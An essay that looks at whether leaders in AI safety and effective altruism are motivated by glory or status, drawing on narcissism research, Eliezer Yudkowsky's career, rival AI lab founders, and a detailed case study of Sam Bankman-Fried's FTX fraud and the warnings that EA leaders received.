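AI safety is a small enough field that the good opinion of a few people can make a career. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes some researchers who publish mainly on the web forum LessWrong instead of in journals. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must win "significant trust" from existing members. Leaders whom this circle admires get readers, recruits and funding, even if outsiders ridicule them. A place in the circle is also more sought after than it used to be. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

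Some leaders also gain fame and access to governments. *Time* put William MacAskill on its cover in 2022. In 2023, Sam Altman toured the world meeting heads of government, and Dario Amodei testified to the US Senate. Such access is poor evidence of motive, because anyone who wants better AI policy has to talk to the people who make it. But it is a reward that few philosophers or software engineers could get any other way.

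A place in history is the largest reward. Someone who runs a good malaria charity may save many thousands of lives, but someone who stopped AI from killing everybody would matter more than any president or general. This can attract leaders whether or not the danger is real, as long as they and the people whose admiration they want believe in it.

### When doing the most good becomes a contest

Effective altruists compare charities by how much good they do per dollar, which can easily lead to comparing people by how much good they have done. That can then become a measure of status, as income is among bankers. This can be very useful, since people competing to save the most lives do more for the world than people competing for wealth. But anyone who cares about their rank also has a reason to overestimate the value of the kind of work they are good at and underestimate the value of everyone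 else's.

Much of this ranking depends on rough guesses. Suppose a donor saves ten lives by giving $50,000 to a charity that saves one for every $5,000. An AI safety researcher guesses that her career will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives saved, which puts her far ahead of the donor. If the true figure is one in a billion, she saves eight expected lives and the donor is ahead. No evidence could show her which figure is right, so she can easily believe the higher one because she wants to matter. The donor can be wishful in a similar way when comparing malaria nets with research that might be useless.

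One weakness of explanations based on status is that they can fit anything. A cynic can treat a leader's talk of status as proof that the leader wants it, and can explain a leader's silence by saying that admitting the motive would be bad for the leader's status. People also hold beliefs because of their upbringing, their friends and the arguments they have read. The charge of glory-seeking is only worth making if it predicts something we wouldn't otherwise expect.

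### What glory-seeking would predict

The table lists five things a glory-seeking leader would probably do. A selfless leader might do any of them too, so the last column gives behaviour that is harder to explain by a wish for glory.

| A glory-seeker would tend to | A selfless leader might also do this because | Evidence against glory-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Claim credit for shared work | Donors and recruits follow a famous name | Corrects journalists who give too much credit |
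| Refuse to share control | The other person might abandon the mission | Accepts limits set by people who share the mission |
| Resist successors | Nobody suitable is ready | Trains candidates and leaves on time |
| Prefer visible work | Persuading the public is the job | Also does useful work that few will ever hear of |
| Attack rivals with the same aim | The rival's plan is dangerous | Helps the rival wherever their plans agree |

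Each sign is weak evidence on its own. If 60% of glory-seekers and 40% of selfless leaders would resist a successor, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Five independent signs of that strength would give a combined ratio of about 7.6, but these signs are not independent. An arrogant leader who cares nothing for glory might show all five because he or she is convinced, perhaps wrongly, that only one plan can work and that nobody else understands it.

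The most detailed record is about control, because OpenAI's founders fought over it in private emails in 2017. Succession is easier for outsiders to observe. Holden Karnofsky has handed over two organisations he helped start, GiveWell to Elie Hassenfeld and Open Philanthropy to Alexander Berger. That counts somewhat in his favour, though less than it would if he had moved on to something obscure. *I'm More Prosocial than Others* links narcissism to helping in public situations. An outsider could therefore look at what a leader does without an audience, although this is hard to find out.

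### Effective altruists who admit wanting glory

Some people in the movement openly say they want status. *Are "Bad People" Really Unwelcome in EA?* was written by someone retraining for a career in AI safety research, who wants "honour and glory, status, and prestige" and traces this to a teenage hope of being remembered like Newton or Einstein. The same person had left a job as a web developer to work on what seemed the most important problem, and had given 10% of a small income in Nigeria to a GiveWell fund. They started giving partly because they believed EA required it, and found that it hurt at first but later became something to brag about.

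The post was a reply to a proposal that EA organisations should refuse to fund people who mainly want power or prestige. Its writer argues that this would exclude many ambitious people for having an ordinary human desire, and that someone who wants glory *for improving the world* will behave just like an altruist. One commenter points out that if a great mathematician such as Terence Tao took a few million dollars to work on AI alignment, presumably only his results would matter. Another thinks EA's real achievement was to redirect the wish for status by giving status to people who are honest and generous. Science works in much the same way, since researchers compete to publish first and everyone else benefits from the discovery.

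Other commenters looked for cases where the two motives would part:

- Someone has a promising idea. Sharing it at once would solve the problem soonest, but working on it alone for a while would make it likelier that they get the credit.
- A researcher realises that a competitor would make better use of a grant. The writer admitted to being unwilling to turn down funding for that reason.
- AI alignment turns out to be impossible. The most useful thing may then be to stop working on it, which wins nobody any fame.
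- A bold project has a small chance of brilliant success and a larger chance of disaster. As one commenter put it, "you don't lose face if everyone goes extinct".

The writer called most such cases contrived. That may be fair for a junior researcher, since almost anything useful they do will also earn them credit, but it is much less convincing for a leader. Chief executives routinely decide who gets a grant, whether to merge with a rival and whether to cancel a famous project, and in these decisions the most useful choice can bring less glory. Using the wish for status to motivate people is probably safe only as long as those who award it can tell whether the work was any good. They mostly can in malaria prevention, but often can't in AI safety.

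Several commenters also argued that punishing candour would backfire, because it rewards people who falsely claim to be pure altruists. This seems right, and most leaders who never mention enjoying the attention probably enjoy it too, so a leader who admits it shouldn't lose much credit.

### How psychologists measure narcissism

Personality psychologists treat narcissism as a trait that everybody has to some degree, distinct from narcissistic personality disorder. In their usual questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, people choose between statements such as "I am more capable than other people" and "There is a lot I can learn from other people". The questionnaire would miss somebody whose vanity consists of feeling uniquely kind.

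Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues (2012) developed a measure of this second kind of narcissism in *Communal Narcissism*. They asked 342 people to write down grandiose thoughts they sometimes had about themselves. Many of these thoughts were about being clever or important, but 310 were about being good. From these the researchers built the Communal Narcissism Inventory, 16 statements that people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). They include "I am the most helpful person I know", "I will be able to solve world poverty" and "I will be famous for increasing people's well-being".

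Across 13 sets of results, the average score was 3.76, near the middle of the scale, so moderate agreement is normal. Scores were fairly stable over eight weeks (a correlation of 0.71) and only weakly correlated with scores on the older inventory (0.27). High scorers also claimed to know more than other people about subjects such as aid organisations and health charities, including items the researchers had made up, but they actually knew no more.

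One study followed 106 psychology students in Berlin working in small groups. Among students who rated themselves as equally kind and conscientious, those with higher communal narcissism got lower ratings from their groupmates, both seven and fourteen weeks after the study began. If that holds for leaders, colleagues' opinions are better evidence than a leader's own account, and a journalist may learn more from interviewing a dozen former employees than from interviewing the leader.

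It is uncertain whether this holds, because the samples were mostly students and internet volunteers, and mostly women. Several of the statements would also give misleading results for anyone whose job is to prevent a catastrophe. The head of a large malaria charity could agree with "I greatly enrich others' lives" because it is true. People who think they are exceptionally caring may also still help others. *Communal narcissism and internet altruistic behavior of Chinese college student* (Li and Zhang, 2026) surveyed 675 students and found that those higher in communal narcissism helped more online, partly because they took more care over the impression they made.

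Observers are bad at spotting communal narcissism without a questionnaire. In an experiment reported in *Too Good to be Liked?*, participants suspected a generous person of it even when that person was modest. They rated how communally narcissistic a person seemed, giving 4.23 to a modest person of ordinary generosity, 5.91 to a modest person who did a lot for others, and 7.71 to a person who did a lot for others and showed off about it.

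Chief executives rarely agree to fill in personality questionnaires, so researchers look for indirect signs of narcissism. *It's all about me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007) scored 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies on four measures: how prominent their photograph was in the annual report, how often press releases named them, how often they said "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the next-best-paid executive. High scorers made more and bigger acquisitions. Their companies had more extreme results, both good and bad, but on average did no better or worse than others.

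Stock analysts who knew some of these executives gave them ratings that agreed well with the index. But in a later test, 601 online volunteers played a chief executive, choosing their own photograph, pay and press releases, and their index scores had a correlation of just 0.26 with the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. Among 97 real managing directors, the correlation was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance. A good year for the imaginary company also raised the volunteers' scores and lowered the directors'. The index therefore seems to measure much besides narcissism.

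This measure would be easy to misuse on the leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei publishes long essays under his own name, which suggests a high score, but the seven Anthropic founders own almost equal numbers of shares, which suggests a low one. In any case, an average over 111 executives is very weak evidence about any one of them. The Communal Narcissism Inventory requires the person to answer it, and scores on it correlate only weakly (0.23) with narcissistic personality disorder. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer professional opinions about public figures they have not examined, and laypeople have even less reason to attempt a diagnosis.

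### Are effective altruists different from other people?

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 self-identified effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 similar members of the public. The effective altruists reported giving away an average of 15.6% of their income, against 10.5% for the organ donors and 3.7% for the public. The effective altruists did better than the public on tests of careful reasoning and worse at identifying the emotions in written statements. Only the organ donors had unusually high empathy. But the effective altruists did not differ significantly from the public in concern for people in distress or in psychopathic traits, which gives little support to the stereotype that they are cold and calculating.

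Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, asked the same people about their moral values. Effective altruists most strongly favoured helping everyone impartially. They also placed less moral value on heroism than either of the other groups did, which is some evidence against the view that the movement is full of would-be saviours. But the scale measures how much people morally value heroism in general, and someone could score low on it and still want to be a saviour.

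A second, more worrying result is that effective altruists were far more willing than the public to accept harming a few people for the benefit of many. The difference was about one standard deviation, which puts the average effective altruist above roughly five in six ordinary people. EA's founding texts reject this idea, but many members seem to find it acceptable. A leader who also believes that humanity's survival is at stake could use it to justify a great deal of harm. Because the attitude isn't selfish, a test for selfishness would not detect it.

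Other research mostly agrees that these donors differ from the public. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, reports that signers of the Giving What We Can pledge were more open-minded than others and cared about a wider range of beings. According to an abstract reproduced in *Other data*, they were also better at recognising fearful faces, which doesn't fit very well with the weakness at reading emotions in text. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* covers six groups of people who had made significant sacrifices for others, and uses honesty-humility, a trait that is low in people who seek gains at others' expense. This trait is closer than narcissism to the ordinary meaning of selflessness.

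All of these studies are of members and donors. People who run organisations are unusual in any movement, and probably more ambitious than other members, so we can't assume the results apply to them.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Critics have long accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of having a saviour complex, a popular, non-clinical term for needing to be the one who rescues others. In 2000, aged 20, he co-founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer traces the modern field of AI alignment to his work there and reports that many leading researchers credit his writing with bringing them into the field.

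The critics' best evidence is an old autobiographical page, which Yudkowsky wrote around the time he founded the institute. In it he said that his efforts could decide whether most of humanity lived or died, and that he was the only person who could make them. At the time he wanted to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. A few years later he concluded that this plan could have killed everyone. He described the mistake at length in essays published in 2008, and he has asked readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person.

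His later writing about heroism is more careful. The hero of his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* believes in "heroic responsibility", which means that you remain responsible for whether a problem gets solved even after you tell a teacher about it. In "Hero Licensing", a dialogue in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he complains that people judge an ambitious project by whether its author has the standing to attempt it, rather than by whether it is likely to work. The argument is convenient for him, since he never went to high school or university, but it is also reasonable and applies equally to everyone else.

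Money is a weak explanation for Yudkowsky's career. MIRI is a nonprofit, so he can't own shares in it, and its Form 990 shows his pay. He introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor, and Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. With those connections, he could probably have had a well-paid job with equity at an AI company, but he has instead told such companies to stop.

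Status is harder to rule out as a motive. In a 2022 essay listing the reasons he expected AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that reading it could not make anyone his peer, since a peer could have written it without prompting. He also said that he had tried very hard to find a replacement before his health got worse, and took his failure as a bad sign for the world. The first remark can seem vain, while the second suggests a lack of vanity. MIRI's history fits the second interpretation a little better, because other people have run the institute for most of its existence, including Nate Soares from 2015 to 2023.

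By then Yudkowsky no longer expected to succeed. In April 2022 he announced that humanity was almost certain to fail and should aim to "die with dignity". In 2024 MIRI said that its technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and began campaigning for a halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller.

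*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online companion, asks why anyone would build a technology that they expect might kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the cynical answer, riches and power before the end, is partly true but exaggerated. They put more weight on optimism, on a culture that has got used to terrifying odds, and on status. They suspect that in 2015 a founder could win money and respect by calling AI a threat to the world, as long as he sounded relaxed about it, whereas people who sounded serious got puzzled looks. They admit to guessing. Their account also flatters them, because they hold that the people who really understood the danger did not start AI companies. It leaves almost no room for a founder who understood their arguments and rejected them.

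On the unfavourable reading, Yudkowsky cast himself as the world's saviour at 20, and when he could not save it he became a prophet of its doom instead. His despair keeps him at the centre of attention, and nobody can prove him wrong until it no longer matters. On the favourable reading, he has worked for 25 years on a problem that brought him mostly ridicule for the first 15 or so, and he has written publicly about his worst mistake. He now asks for an international ban that governments would have to negotiate and enforce, and they would get most of the credit if it succeeded.

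The favourable reading explains more. If Yudkowsky had mainly wanted to be the saviour, he would have had good reason to keep promising a solution that only he could find. Instead he admitted failure, which must have lost MIRI some donors and recruits. The early page is still good evidence that he wanted a unique role when he was young, and he may well want one now. We can't tell from either reading whether his judgement is impartial. His fame now depends on the danger being extreme, so we should examine his record of predictions. In one well-known disagreement, he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave less than 8%. Two AI companies reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but one forecast is weak evidence of how well he predicts.

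### Founding a safer rival

AI companies that promise safety tend to be founded by people who distrust an existing one. Elon Musk helped to create OpenAI after falling out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Musk later started xAI, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. These founders may all have had good reason for their distrust, but they can't all have founded the safest company, and each became far more important than they would have by joining a nonprofit or campaigning for regulation.

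Another AI company makes the world safer only if its chance of being first to build extremely powerful AI, multiplied by the amount it would then lower the risk of catastrophe, is greater than the risk it adds by making everyone hurry. Suppose it has a 25% chance of being first and would then cut the risk by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is 2.5 points, so if the extra competition adds 3 points, the overall risk rises by half a point, even though the founder was right about being more careful.

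A wish for glory would probably lead founders to overrate their chance of winning and their own carefulness, and to believe too readily that the race was happening anyway. That last belief is sometimes true, and a selfless founder could hold it. Musk was unusually frank about his reasons in remarks from 2025 that *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes. He said that he had dragged his feet on AI for years, then realised that it was happening with or without him and decided "I'd rather be a participant". He added that even if the result were bad for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it. The wish to be there has nothing to do with the good of others, though he also said that he expected AI to turn out well.

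Some people within AI safety argue that the field is *structurally* power-seeking, because its strategies tend to increase its power whatever its members' motives. AI safety groups raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, favour people who share their worries when hiring and making grants, recruit students, and argue for keeping some research and models secret. Every advocacy group does a few of these things. AI safety groups may do more of them because they reason backwards from a goal, and power helps with almost any goal. Many also believe that time is short and that everyone else will act too late.

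If this is right, the fact that a leader gathers power is only weak evidence that he or she is hungry for it. It also explains why outsiders react so strongly. They can't see motives, and they know that people who want power usually have a good-sounding argument for it, so they look at who would end up in charge. Critics of AI safety have attacked its billionaire funders, asked whose values the machines will have, and rallied around open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. A sensible person might do the same without thinking that any AI safety leader was a liar.

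People who make this argument recommend work that spreads power or makes it more legitimate, such as informing the public and designing rules that stop anyone from controlling too much. They also prefer competent officials to officials who already agree with them. Some of their colleagues reply that they should get good at winning power struggles instead, because a group that holds back and loses prevents nothing. But as AI becomes more valuable, people with far more talent for such struggles will join in.

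The same critics are wary of anyone who feels personally obliged to *ensure* that AI goes well, which is close to what Yudkowsky's hero means by responsibility. Other people can always wreck a plan, so someone who believes their plan must not fail has a reason to control them. When they resist, the plan looks less secure and more control seems necessary. A leader could repeat this cycle several times while motivated only by concern for others.

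## Sam Bankman-Fried's public claims and private record

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies, and controlled Alameda Research, a firm that traded them for its own profit. By early 2022 he was effective altruism's most celebrated donor. That November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange couldn't pay them because Alameda had taken about $8 billion of it. His trial revealed private messages, accounts and conversations of a kind outsiders almost never see, so anyone can compare them with what he had said about himself in public.

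### What he said and what he gave

Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. According to TIME's March 2023 article *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a well-paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". He joined the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his pay. In 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started Alameda to do the same on a larger scale. They planned to donate half of its profits.

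Bankman-Fried promised more as his fortune grew. It peaked at $26.5 billion, according to The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*. He promised to give it all away and said publicly that he took big financial risks because he wanted to help as many people as possible, as Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* recounts. He told interviewers that he would keep about 1% of what he earned, or at least $100,000 a year.

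His main charity, the FTX Future Fund, gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months of 2022. That is about 0.6% of his peak fortune, though the comparison is a little unfair because he had been rich for only a couple of years and couldn't have sold most of his holdings quickly. More seriously, prosecutors said he used customers' deposits for charitable contributions, among other things, and giving away other people's money is no sacrifice. The donations he made from his Jane Street salary were much smaller, but they are better evidence of altruism because he had earned the money and few people were watching.

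Bloomberg reported that Bankman-Fried "drives a Corolla, sleeps on a beanbag". He wore shorts and T-shirts to meet heads of state and rarely combed his hair. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, told the jury that the two of them at first had more expensive company cars in the Bahamas, and that he suggested swapping them for a Corolla and a Honda Civic because it would be better for their image. She said he also told her that his hair had helped his bonuses at Jane Street and FTX's image.

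### How he reasoned about rules and risk

A few days before FTX went bankrupt, Ellison had told her staff how the money disappeared. Alameda had borrowed heavily to make long-term investments. When crypto prices crashed in the spring of 2022, its lenders asked for their money back, and Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. She said that Bankman-Fried and two other executives knew.

Bankman-Fried called the collapse a series of mistakes. He wrote that each step had seemed reasonable on its own and that he had only just realised what they added up to. Ellison's testimony is hard to reconcile with this. When a lender asked to see Alameda's finances in June 2022, she prepared seven versions of the balance sheet, most of which disguised how much Alameda owed FTX. She testified that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid the debt. That choice would have been deliberate, even if he had lost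 track of billions because the company was badly run. Three of his four closest deputies, including Ellison, pleaded guilty and testified that he had told them to use customer deposits to fill the holes at Alameda, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*.

Ellison also said that Bankman-Fried described himself to her as a utilitarian who judged acts only by how much they increased overall wellbeing, and told her that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that framework. She said that working with him had gradually made her more comfortable with dishonesty. According to Ellison, he also told her that he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good.

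Ellison had a reason to tell prosecutors what they wanted to hear, because she was hoping for a lighter sentence. But Bankman-Fried had said much the same in public. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the good in the world and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would play and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected amount of good by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 840.

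Few people would accept that gamble with their own savings, because a second fortune would improve their lives less than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that charity is different because a second billion dollars buys nearly as many malaria nets as the first, so a donor should accept risks that a person spending on himself would refuse. This argument has some merit when a donor gambles with his own money and is one of thousands of donors, but it's a terrible argument for gambling with deposits that customers had never agreed to risk.

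### Property and politics

Customers' money also went on "real estate, political contributions, and investments", according to the appeal court's opinion, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*. FTX, its senior executives and Bankman-Fried's parents bought about $121 million of property in the Bahamas. He and several colleagues lived in a penthouse that had cost about $30 million. Prosecutors said over $100 million of customer funds went on political spending before the 2022 midterm elections. The property and political spending together exceeded the amount the Future Fund gave away.

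Some of this spending is ambiguous. FTX used many of the properties to house staff, and much of the political money supported candidates who promised to prepare for pandemics, a long-standing EA cause. But Bankman-Fried also managed his reputation in politics, much as he had with the Corolla. He gave openly to Democrats and hid his donations to Republicans, some made in colleagues' names. After the collapse, he told an interviewer that he had hidden them because reporters would have been upset.

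### The messages to Vox

On 15 November 2022, four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged private Twitter messages with Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. She asked whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", and whether people simply like winners and hate losers. According to Fox News, he replied, "Yeah. I mean that's not *all* of it but it's a lot." When she said he had been good at talking about ethics, he said he had to be, because reputations are partly made of it.

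Critics often treat this as a confession that he never believed in effective altruism. Townhall's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) quotes only the word "Yeah", and the New Republic says he admitted that his altruism cloaked a scramble for wealth and power. But Piper had just been asking about a narrower point, his earlier statement to her that people shouldn't do wrong for the sake of a greater good, which he now disowned. *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a discussion on an EA forum, points out that "the ethics stuff" may therefore have meant his talk of moral limits. On that reading, he was admitting to being a more ruthless utilitarian than he had pretended, which is nearly the opposite of not caring about doing good.

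The messages alone don't show which he meant, and he may not have had one clear meaning. He later said he had thought he was talking to a friend and hadn't intended the messages to be public. Piper disputed that they were friends and said she had emailed him from her Vox account to tell him she was writing about the exchange. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, was puzzled that anyone so cynical would be so open about it. A calculating fraudster had good reason to keep quiet that week, so the messages are at least poor evidence that he was calculating carefully.

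### The sentence, the appeal and the pardon campaign

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy in November 2023. His lawyers asked for leniency, arguing that he made decisions with mathematics and without malice. At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand. Kaplan said that he had known his conduct was criminal and had bet that he wouldn't be caught. The judge thought that a desire for enormous political influence had motivated him. Kaplan also cited the coin flip as a reason to fear that Bankman-Fried would do serious harm again, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

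Kaplan had watched Bankman-Fried testify and had seen far more evidence than most commentators, so his view deserves weight. But he didn't have to decide why Bankman-Fried wanted influence. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president one day. That prospect might appeal to a vain man or to a utilitarian who wanted to prevent pandemics.

Bankman-Fried has argued ever since that his customers lost nothing in the end. The bankruptcy lawyers recovered enough to repay them with interest, partly by selling FTX's shares in Anthropic, which he had bought for $500 million. But they valued each customer's crypto at the low prices of November 2022, so many people missed the later rise in prices. Molly White, in *Annotated*, compares his early claims of solvency with court filings and testimony, and notes that FTX's new chief executive told Congress there was "clearly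 not" evidence for some of them. Kaplan compared the repayment argument to a thief asking for a lower sentence because he had taken the loot to Las Vegas and won. The success of a lucky investment is also not evidence of why he took the deposits.

A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion on 12 June 2026. It found "overwhelming evidence" that he had "knowingly and intentionally committed large-scale fraud", according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. The court relied partly on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that a person who gets money by telling an important lie can be guilty of fraud without intending to leave the victim poorer. So the conviction establishes that he lied to get the money, but not what he ultimately wanted it for.

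He petitioned the Supreme Court in September, arguing that Kaplan had let prosecutors suggest that customers suffered huge losses while stopping the defence from showing that FTX could repay them. The court should decide by the end of the year whether to hear the case, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). He had also written his own motion for a new trial, but asked in April to withdraw it because he didn't expect a fair hearing from Kaplan.

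His other hope is a presidential pardon, which he requested in June. *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency* (Keely, 2026) reports that Trump said in January he didn't plan to grant one, and that the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against clemency in July. Mediaite's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Fraud Appeal Denied* describes his online praise of Trump and his jailhouse interview with Tucker Carlson, who was then an ally of the president. Prosecutors had already filed a list of ideas for restoring his reputation, written after the collapse, that included going on Carlson's show and coming out as a Republican. His political views may have changed, but what he says while asking for a pardon is not good evidence that they have.

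### Was the altruism a front?

The simplest explanation is that Bankman-Fried wanted money and power and used effective altruism to get them. Rich effective altruists provided Alameda's first capital, including a $110 million loan from Jaan Tallinn, on terms ordinary lenders would hardly have matched. The movement also supplied committed staff and an admirable story to tell customers. This explanation fits the Corolla and the hidden donations. It also fits the experience of early colleagues, who believed he had agreed to own 40% of Alameda but then found he had registered himself as its sole owner.

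The theory that Bankman-Fried faked his altruism doesn't fit his early life very well. He gave away half his salary in his early twenties, years before he needed anything from the movement, and kept up the same interests in private. Colleagues who later testified against him still described him as a utilitarian. If he was pretending, he would have had to start as a student, at considerable expense, without knowing that crypto would later make the deception profitable.

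Bankman-Fried may have been a sincere utilitarian who took ruinous risks, but that would explain only part of his conduct. It would explain his early giving, the coin flip, his contempt for rules, and why he kept expanding when a merely greedy billionaire could have retired. By his own standard, however, the fraud was a terrible bet, because it endangered about a million customers and the reputation of every cause he supported. A careful utilitarian would have counted those harms. Sincere utilitarianism also doesn't explain why he needed to own all of Alameda, unless he believed that nobody else would use the money as well.

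A third possibility is that he had mixed motives and deceived himself. He may have wanted both to do good and to be the most important person doing it, and then come to see whatever enlarged his empire as best for the world. His idea of solvency looks like an example. White remarks that Bankman-Fried uses his own definition, under which FTX was solvent because its assets exceeded its debts, even though customers couldn't withdraw their money. He could easily have believed that he had only borrowed the deposits and would soon put them back.

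Bankman-Fried could have deceived himself about whether FTX would repay its customers, but hardly about whether the balance sheet he sent to a lender was misleading. This explanation is also suspect because some mixture of motives will fit nearly any life. MacAskill suggested a less calculating version in 2024. Drawing on Harvard professor Eugene Soltes's research into white-collar criminals, he argued that they rarely weigh costs and benefits, and often have little gut feeling that they are hurting anyone.

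Bankman-Fried seems most likely to have had mixed motives, mainly because his early donations would have been hard to fake, yet he later told lies that are difficult to excuse. This should worry effective altruists more than a simple con would, because sincere members whose belief in their own importance makes them dangerous are much harder to keep out of a movement than impostors, who could in principle be excluded.

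### What the movement's leaders knew

Alameda's managers stopped trusting Bankman-Fried within months. *Understanding FTX's crimes* quotes Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* on Modelbot, an automated trading program that some staff feared could lose all of Alameda's $170 million within an hour. Mac Aulay got him to agree to run it only while he and at least one other person watched. After she went home to sleep, he turned it on and fell asleep.

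In April 2018 four executives confronted Bankman-Fried in a conference room, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. In their planning document, which TIME obtained, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He left the room without a word and refused the offer the next day. The management team resigned, and about half of the 30 employees also left.

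Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the Future Fund, about Bankman-Fried. The warnings were that he was dishonest, had taken full ownership of the company despite promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer who was with Mac Aulay during one phone call with MacAskill, says he "basically took Sam's side". Bouscal is a close friend of Mac Aulay, so she isn't a neutral witness, but an email between senior effective altruists also records that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

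Bankman-Fried was then on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action, according to a source in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. He left the board in 2019, the year the centre looked into its dealings with Alameda. The centre didn't tell TIME why he left.

By 2022 MacAskill was endorsing Bankman-Fried without reservation. He called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on a podcast and advised the Future Fund. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him offering to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Some people in the movement were more sceptical. That August, before FTX collapsed, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer complained to *The New Yorker* that Bankman-Fried had too much influence.

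After the collapse, MacAskill wrote of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures, the centre's parent charity. Karnofsky didn't respond. The investigators later reported no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Britain's charity regulator held its own inquiry. In interviews in 2024, MacAskill said he had known about the dispute at Alameda but hadn't concluded from it that Bankman-Fried might be a fraudster.

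That is believable. The people who gave the warnings say they had no evidence of specific crimes and never imagined a fraud on this scale. FTX didn't exist until 2019. Professional investors, who had strong reasons to scrutinise the company, lost $1.7 billion. It would be unfair to blame philosophers for missing hidden loans that these investors also missed.

However, MacAskill had reason to answer Musk more carefully even if he didn't suspect fraud. Several people had told him that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, and some of them had given up their jobs over it. FTX's professional investors presumably hadn't heard this. MacAskill could have declined to vouch for Bankman-Fried, or mentioned that former colleagues had serious complaints.

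### Did the money affect their judgement?

One person who worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich, and called it "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist". The Future Fund gave about $33 million, a fifth of its known total, to organisations connected to MacAskill: $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $17.9 million to the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and $1.2 million to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

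Friendship and internal politics probably explain the leaders' first response to the warnings about Bankman-Fried at least as well as money does. The leaders received the most serious warnings in 2018, when he wasn't yet a billionaire and his company had just lost half its staff. He was a promising donor, but he was also MacAskill's friend and protégé, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the centre. Karnofsky's organisation gave grants itself and didn't need any from Bankman-Fried.

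Money better explains what happened in 2022. By then, reopening the old complaints could have cost the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. MacAskill had capped his own income, so he could hardly have wanted the grants for himself. But he believed they would help save the future of humanity, and an unselfish hope like that can also bias judgement.

People with their own money at stake reacted differently in 2018. After the walkout, some of the wealthy effective altruists who had lent to Alameda asked for much of their money back. They shared the movement's beliefs and many of its friendships, but they would lose money if the critics were right, whereas organisations that hoped for donations would lose money by listening to the critics.

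### Which checks would have helped

Most of the signs that impressed people cost Bankman-Fried very little:

| What people saw | What it cost him | What someone could have asked |
|---|---|---|
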